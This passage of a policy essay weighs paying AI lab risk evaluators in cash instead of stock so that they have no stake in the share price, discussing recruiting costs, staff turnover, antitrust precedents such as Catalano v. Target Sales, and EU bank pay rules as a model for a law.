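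If the lab pays less in total, some of the people who accept will care more than average about its mission, but others will have had no better offer. Anthropic's history doesn't settle which effect is larger. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, at a time when its stock was a gamble. But they also joined because its founders had left OpenAI over safety, so they might have come however they were paid. Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown past 5,000 people. The stock's rapid rise may have contributed, but growing that fast would have required hiring from outside the safety community anyway.

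The effect of losing staff to rivals also depends on who leaves. If a cautious lab lost fifty of its best engineers to a faster rival, the lab might become more careful while the industry as a whole sped up. Losing risk evaluators is much less likely to have this effect, because their main skill is finding problems, and a rival that hired them would gain some of that skill.

### Paying only risk evaluators in cash

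In the earlier example, recruits who were 90% confident in the lab's stock would want $5.2 million in cash over four years in place of a $4 million grant, or about $290,000 more a year. Paying that extra amount to 100 evaluators would cost $29 million a year, and paying it to all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff would cost about $1.5 billion a year. Both totals would probably be lower in practice, since not everyone is so confident and cautious recruits would accept less than $4 million in cash.

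The number of people who might leave differs just as much. If a tenth of those affected left, the lab would have to replace ten people under a policy for evaluators only, or 530 under one for all employees. Evaluators' main alternatives outside the labs, such as AISI and METR, already pay in cash, and usually much less than the labs do. To get stock elsewhere, an evaluator would have to join another lab's evaluation team or give up evaluation work.

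Envy would be a problem after a boom. An evaluator who took $600,000 in cash in March 2025 would be working with an engineer whose grant had become worth $8.9 million. She might well regret her choice, but she couldn't undo it by leaving, because a rival would grant her stock at current prices. The lab would instead have trouble in its next round of hiring, because good candidates would remember what happened to her.

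Moving from engineering to evaluation would be awkward too. An engineer with $5.2 million of unvested stock won't become an evaluator if she has to give it up, so the lab would need to convert it into cash instalments at the current price. An evaluator who expects a $4 million stock grant when she returns to engineering, however, has no financial reason to keep the share price high beforehand, because a lower price would mean she receives more shares.

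Paying only evaluators in cash therefore avoids most of the recruiting cost. Extending cash pay to the executives who approve releases would cost much more per person, because some of them could get offers like Meta's. But there are few of these executives, and leaving them out would keep the largest conflicts of interest in place.

### Acting alone, by agreement or under a law

A single lab could pay its evaluators in cash without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It alone would find recruiting harder, but it could advertise that its safety staff had no stake in its share price. Amodei uses this kind of advantage to put pressure on rivals. He asks new hires who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to write to the companies they turned down and explain this, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). He says that after about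 five such letters, the other company gets sick of it and often copies the practice.

That account comes from the person who devised the method, and the method works only for practices that recruits like. Researchers would probably welcome a rule that gave evaluators more independence, provided it didn't cut researchers' pay. Ending their stock grants would be less likely to attract them to a lab. So labs could plausibly choose to copy each other in paying evaluators in cash, but they are unlikely to do so for all staff.

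If the leading labs all switched from stock to cash or diversified assets together, none would lose staff to the others because of the change. But US antitrust law forbids competing employers from agreeing on what to pay, and the Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes. In 2015, Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees over a related practice, agreeing not to recruit one another's staff.

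An agreement among labs on the form of pay might count as price-fixing even if each company remained free to decide the amount. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), the Supreme Court treated an agreement among beer wholesalers to stop giving shops interest-free credit as price-fixing, even though each wholesaler still set its own prices. A good motive might not protect the labs. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

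A rule covering only evaluators, as part of a wider standard on independent testing, would be more likely to survive an antitrust challenge than a general ban on stock. The labs could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter wouldn't stop employees from suing. It would be safer for each lab to announce its own policy without discussing pay with its rivals, but the labs would then lose much of the benefit of acting together.

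A law would avoid the antitrust problem and bind labs that would never volunteer. European banking law offers a partial model. The Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires banks to pay staff in control functions, such as risk management, according to their own objectives, independently of how well the business they check performs. But it also requires banks to pay at least half of many senior employees' bonuses in shares or similar instruments, so that those employees share in later losses. The two rules are hard to reconcile for a senior risk manager, and legislators writing a law for AI labs would have to decide which mattered more.

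The more lab staff the law covered, the more it would help employers outside it. If Congress stopped the largest labs from granting stock to anyone, engineers could leave for a start-up, a foreign lab or a company just below the legal threshold, and take their knowledge with them. A law limited to evaluators and the people who approve releases would give few other employees a reason to leave. It would still need to define those roles by the work people do, or a lab could keep paying its evaluators in stock by changing their job titles.

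Researchers may have more influence than any of these routes suggests. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion inside their companies. A lab can't easily refuse a few sought-after evaluators who ask for cash instead of stock, and they can ask without an agreement among employers or permission from Congress.
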